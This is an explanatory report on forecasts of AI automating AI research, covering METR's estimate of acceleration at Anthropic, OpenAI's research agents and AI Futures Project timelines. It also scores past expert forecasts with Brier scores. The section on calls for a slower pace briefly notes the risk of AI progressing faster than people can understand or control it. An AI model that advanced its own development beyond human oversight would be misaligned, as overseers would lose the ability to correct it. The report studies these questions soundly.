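A company could have good reason to spend heavily on computing power even if it agreed with the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. Investors need larger models to be worth more than they cost, and a model that writes software or answers customers' questions can earn a great deal without being AGI.

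## Forecasts of AI doing AI research

AI that builds AI is first on Benaich's list of themes for 2026. It bears on every other forecast in the field because, if AI systems speed up AI research, forecasts based on the pace of human research will give dates that are too late.

### The feedback loop

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results. Better models can do more of this work, which brings the next models sooner. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because a company can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. In the extreme case, known as an intelligence explosion, years of progress would take months or less.

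A shortage of computing power could weaken this loop. Researchers have to train and test models to find out whether an idea works, and a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If a project takes 100 hours and AI eliminates 90 of them, people still need ten hours for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times faster. If AI eliminates only 26 hours, the project can go at most 1.35 times faster.

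AI research also has diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. Suppose AI ability, on some scale, doubles in 12 months. If better AI researchers make each later doubling take 80% as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and any number of them would fit into five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months) until some other limit stopped them. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling takes 110% as long as the last, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. A forecast of an explosion therefore needs an estimate of the ratio between successive doubling times, as well as a date for automation.

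### What ESPAI's respondents expected

In the 2023 ESPAI round, respondents expected the AI researcher's job to be automated much later than many other milestones. The published results show it on a long-range chart with surgeons, while truck drivers and retail salespeople are on a chart of much nearer dates. Respondents expected AI to do parts of the job far sooner, such as fine-tuning a language model by 2028. AI can begin to speed up AI research before the whole job is automated, because a company benefits as soon as its models do part of the work.

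Grace and colleagues also asked about the explosion argument directly. It holds that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in under five years this could make progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave an "even chance", an option covering 41% to 60%, that the argument is broadly correct. Two further questions concerned the years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

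| Median probability | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

An even chance of an explosion may be compatible with only a 20% chance of much faster progress after two years, because the argument allows almost five years. Someone could consistently answer 20% for two years, 40% for five and 80% for thirty, figures that lie on a straight line when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. That 40% is just below the "even chance" range. A respondent who expected progress to become five times faster might also consider the argument "broadly correct".

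The lower figures for vastly superhuman AI are also consistent with the others, because millions of copies of a system no better than a good human researcher could greatly speed up technological progress without any of them being vastly better than people at every profession.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. The only median that changed was the probability of superhuman AI within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same seven years, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047. Expectations about what would follow HLMI may have changed less because nothing in those years had tested whether AI could speed up its own development.

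The two questions in the table cover only what happens once machines can do every task. They leave out the earlier period that AI companies are in now, when AI does a growing share of the research under human direction.

### LEAP's indirect questions

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of LEAP, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, to learn what panelists thought about the feedback loop. Apart from a coding benchmark, the published highlights mostly concern things that the loop might affect:

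| | Starting level | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million (third quarter of 2025) | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| Capacity of very large data centers worldwide | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts in 2030 |

Value per employee would grow by about 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year after that. Data-center capacity would grow by about 17% a year, in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. None of these forecasts looks like an explosion, though someone who expects one could still give the same answers.

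Junior hiring is an especially poor measure of how much AI research the respondents expect AI to do. The junior share of hiring had already fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, so it has little room to fall further. One forecaster expected companies to replace junior staff with AI tools and outside contractors, while others pointed to the wider economy. If both groups answer 7%, the median doesn't distinguish between their explanations. Company value is also a poor measure because investor enthusiasm alone can raise it. Some panelists attributed the high valuations and data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

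Data-center capacity is more closely related to the loop because experiments need chips. But the same data centers also serve customers, and the forecast does not divide the capacity between the two uses.

The best of the indirect questions may be when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the median member of the public by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2033. All three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such companies would show that AI can replace most of a workforce, but they might sell software or advertising and do no AI research.

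METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study on faster AI research. METR thought that, if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on challenging projects that take months. It also noted economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress, but that there is a real risk of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it.

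This is a petition, so it does not measure the views of colleagues who did not sign. Its signers ask for the ability to slow down, which someone could support while hoping never to need it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2023 round, about 35% chose a slower pace over the current speed or a faster one. The difference could come from three years of rapid progress, a different sample or different answer options, and only a repeat of the 2023 question could separate these causes.

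Neither result is a forecast. A researcher can want a pause because an intelligence explosion seems likely, or because one seems unlikely but would be disastrous. Support for slowing down also affects the forecasts, since a government that acted on it could delay the milestones researchers are predicting.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on work inside the company, says that OpenAI built an "automated research intern" on schedule. OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so a system could qualify while failing at many such tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, also under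 human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding for inference (running finished models).

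A 46% success rate does not mean that research goes 46% faster. Suppose every task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's work takes 20 minutes, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails:

| Type of task | Agent succeeds | Average human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 58 minutes | 3.1 times |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 117 minutes | 1.5 times |
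| Inference coding | 25% | 155 minutes | 1.2 times |

The real gains could be larger, because a failed attempt may still be useful and a researcher can run several agents at once, or smaller if researchers miss mistakes. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the agents' progress.

OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers spend on agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but spending and code are inputs to research and don't measure discoveries. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably would not rise as fast as these metrics, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

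### Anthropic's own figures

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. At that rate, the share would reach 100% in about 15 months, near the end of 2027, though there is no particular reason to expect a constant rate, since companies usually automate the easiest work first.

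Anthropic's staff also estimate, informally, that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That is much more than automating 26% of the work could achieve alone. Even if the automated work took no human time, staff would have to do the remaining 74% about nine times faster to be 12 times as productive overall.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a May 2026 report on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) cited an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's time savings on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. For example, someone might believe that AI had cut the time by 20% when it had added 20%. Surveys have also tended to show larger gains than field experiments. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) thought a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk,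 partly because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but the results are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's code output had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In an analysis that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa showed that two different situations could produce this figure. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code is worth little because other work has become the bottleneck. In the other, coding has sped up much less, but each extra piece of code is worth more. The analysis is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

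### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The assessment is the most detailed outside examination so far of the loop in which AI helps improve AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

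METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling in its summary without mentioning that it applied only to well-specified tasks. The omission matters because much of a researcher's job is deciding which tasks to specify.

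The public evidence rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on how analysts handle the data:

| Analysis | Estimated rate, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
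| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the value of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from public models alone fit a different explanation, in which progress was steady except for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. Adding recent internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models.

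A new training method can speed up AI progress without AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and found acceleration in three of the measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models are a less convincing explanation of METR's result, because they were already in use during much of METR's comparison period.

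METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

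Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The figure is therefore closer to an expert judgment than to a measurement.

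METR's estimate is also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because the doubling can be observed or expected.

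### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI ability depends on computing power and on improvements in methods, which let developers get more from the same chips. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in ability. To double that growth while computing power grows at its old pace, methods have to contribute 1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.

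Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten. This means each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, a bigger gain than hiring nine colleagues per researcher, because large teams lose time to coordination.

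Cotra points out that this is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the factor of 12 comes from the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on the square root. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take less than four times as much labor if labor counted for 70% of discovery and experiments for 30%, but about 21 times as much if the weights were reversed.

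### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's estimate immediately affected forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

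The group estimated these dates assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, though it urges one. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

The definition is more demanding than OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher under human supervision, yet the forecast date is earlier than OpenAI's target of March 2028. A company's target isn't directly comparable to a forecaster's median, but outside forecasters usually don't give earlier dates than a leading lab.

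The group reached its dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods draw on the same company's data, so the similar dates are not independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was their biggest single source, and they acknowledge that the staff estimates may be too optimistic.

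The last method starts from a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which the group derived from METR's estimate. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this would be at the top of his range.

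Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, so the February 2027 date comes from the few runs that matched METR's figure. Because something so unlikely seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, which would make those runs a weak guide to what comes next. The group considered several reasons why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

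The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the time horizon that full automation would require from three years to one.

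In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers, which assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the gain doubles every six months, they will work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after a year and a half. In the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

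### From a faster pace to an explosion

METR's estimate covers only one recent period. It can't distinguish a pace of progress that has doubled and will stay there from one that will double again next year, and only the second leads to an explosion. To tell them apart, forecasters need to know how much extra progress each further increase in automated research brings, given the limits from experiments, hard tasks and diminishing returns. This is the ratio between successive doublings in the earlier example, and no one has published a measurement of it.

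ESPAI comes close to asking for this with its question about how much less progress there would have been with half as much effort from researchers. But respondents answer for the past decade, when people did nearly all the work. The analysis of bottlenecks at Anthropic would be more relevant, but it is redacted, so outsiders have only METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle for a year.

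A series of measurements would help, and Lifland and colleagues took a step toward this by also requiring their model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. This moved the forecast date later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be very fast growth, but METR's range is wide enough that the true rise could be much smaller.

METR's estimate and OpenAI's success rates mostly concern tasks that a person has already defined, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can choose worthwhile questions and recognize promising results, as a superhuman AI researcher must. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, which suggests that these abilities were still far behind in 2026. The 2027 forecasts are plausible if these abilities improve as quickly as coding has. Otherwise, companies could have very fast AI engineers and still depend on a few people to decide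 what to build.

GovAI proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Survey designers could also write questions about regularly published figures of this kind. LEAP, for example, could ask its panelists what METR will estimate a year from now, and what they would expect if computing power for experiments stopped growing.

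## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Many of the dates in expert surveys are still decades away, but a good number of forecasters' shorter-range predictions can now be checked. Most forecasts of AI's technical abilities were too low, and those for mathematics were far too low. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have a more mixed record.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

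Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. In 2022, for example, forecasters considered when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%:

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
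|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 by saying 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.30 by saying 100%. Without squaring, the same forecaster would do better by exaggerating, with an expected score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

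The logarithmic score, which uses the same formula as the log loss for fitting curves, also rewards honesty, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gave the olympiad result a 0% chance would get a Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' score, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. One surprising outcome is weak evidence about calibration. Someone who correctly gives each of 40 unrelated events a 2.3% chance has a 61% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

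A long run of errors in the same direction is better evidence, as long as the errors have separate causes, but in AI they often share one. A new training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading within months. A forecaster who didn't foresee the method will underestimate all three scores, and those errors are closer to one mistake than to three.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

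The olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in 2022. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual results on four AI questions:

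| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000. If a single cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. Even the higher figure suggests that superforecasters were underestimating AI progress in general, rather than just being unlucky on the olympiad question.

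Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, where experts made larger errors than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may expect technologies in their own field to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

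The tournament also compared participants' forecasts with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Individual participants did not beat either formula, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

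### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its followers to forecast the coming year. The 421 participants came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than the researchers ESPAI surveyed, and three quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

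Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
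| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% raised the error from about six percentage points to about 13. The RE-Bench result is less precise than it looks because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems.

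Four of the five benchmark results were above the forecast. If each result were equally likely to land above or below its forecast, there would be about a 19% chance of four or more landing above, so these results are not clear evidence of bias in the forecasts.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey told participants that the companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was $4.7 billion, but that figure was outdated and the true one was closer to $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

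The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do.

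### LEAP's early results

Nearly all the LEAP forecasts about AI that can be checked so far have been too low. In LEAP's fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

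A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The previous four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. The objection is fair as a comment on how much AI had improved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time. But the panel was forecasting the best score, which counts even if it was partly luck.

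Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may be based on different problems, since the benchmark's questions change over time.

Todd's LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath were 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By May, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate had already passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and was about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

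Forecasts of AI's use and revenue were also too low. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

These results are not independent, because better models raise scores on all the tests and also bring in more customers. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, the same bias appeared in the 2022 tournament, which used different questions and mostly different benchmarks, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

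### Why AI Digest's forecasts were closer

AI Digest's participants and LEAP's panelists gave very different forecasts for FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, the median AI Digest participant expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. About eight months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and that was high for LEAP. The LEAP panelists had seen more evidence and were forecasting a later date, both of which should have raised their forecasts.

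Differences in who answered probably explain part of this. People who follow AI Digest and expect human-level machines by 2030 will tend to expect high test scores in the meantime. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, and the panel as a whole expects AGI much later. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a fast year and inaccurate in a slow one, whether or not its members understand the technology better.

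The timing of the forecasts also mattered. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 ranked participants made their forecasts after the announcement. A rise to 40% within a year is much easier to imagine from 24% than from 2%. LEAP's panelists answered later, but Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would continue or fade. Todd reports often forecasting halfway between the two.

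The questions differed too. AI Digest asked mainly about benchmarks on which AI was already improving quickly, so participants could extend a trend. LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, of which the leading models had each solved one out of 15, so its panelists had almost no trend to extend. AI Digest's participants made their worst benchmark forecast on Cybench. Epoch AI found from their written reasons that some had argued from the difficulty of the test instead of extending its past scores.

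AI Digest's 2026 survey closed in January. If LEAP had asked its panel some of the same questions that month, in the same words, any gap between the two groups' forecasts would have come from differences between the respondents.

### Solving famous problems in mathematics

No group's forecasts for mathematics were close to what happened. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Those forecasts point to 2045 and 2050. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for solving such a problem.

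In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

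The median date was therefore about 28 years too late. But respondents who chose 2054 still gave earlier dates some chance. The simplest gamma curve (k = 1) with a median of 30 years gives about a 4% chance of success within the first two years.

LEAP had asked a slightly easier question: would AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? The Riemann proof clearly qualifies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports how widely the experts disagreed:

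| LEAP experts | Chance by 2040 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Top quartile | 81% | 0.04 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Bottom quartile | 30% | 0.49 |

The Brier score ignores timing, so these respectable-looking scores don't show the size of the error. A forecaster who said 60% would still have scored 0.16 if the proof had come in December 2040. Forecasts with shorter deadlines show the error more clearly. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea.

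Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did foresee the progress in July 2025, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but among thousands of public predictions a few will be right by luck, and a single success or failure is weak evidence about calibration.

### ESPAI's other task dates

ESPAI's forecasts for other tasks have a less one-sided record:

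| Task | Survey round | 50% chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 2023 | 2045 | Done, about 19 years early |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably done early |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Due next year |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2016 | 2031 | Still open |

The evidence on fine-tuning is indirect. RE-Bench includes a fine-tuning problem, and by the end of 2025 AI's average score on the problems tested exceeded the level set by human experts. Respondents also expected AI to take much longer to produce a machine learning paper. In 2025, a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, accepted a paper generated by the AI Scientist-v2 system. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, so whether this meets the milestone depends on what counts as a paper.

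The 2016 dates show the opposite tendency. In newer rounds, researchers gave later dates for most of the same tasks, so they had come to think that many of the original dates were too early. Correcting for this in 2023 by adding a few years to every date would have made the mathematics forecasts even worse.

### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

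Todd is also one of the forecasters in the comparison. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The review reports that three of his five formal LEAP forecasts were within the stated range and two were much too low. But it supports his existing view that people should take early dates seriously, and he chose which questions to include. Results from the 2022 tournament's AI questions independently support the ranking of experts above superforecasters. The verdict on company leaders is harder to check. They rarely state probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and a reader has to decide which of their many remarks were forecasts.

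Todd points out that when test scores improve exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a few months and expects another two points in the next few will soon forecast far too low a score.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month in enough detail to check. Its authors grade it by comparing the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

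The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 0.65 times as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

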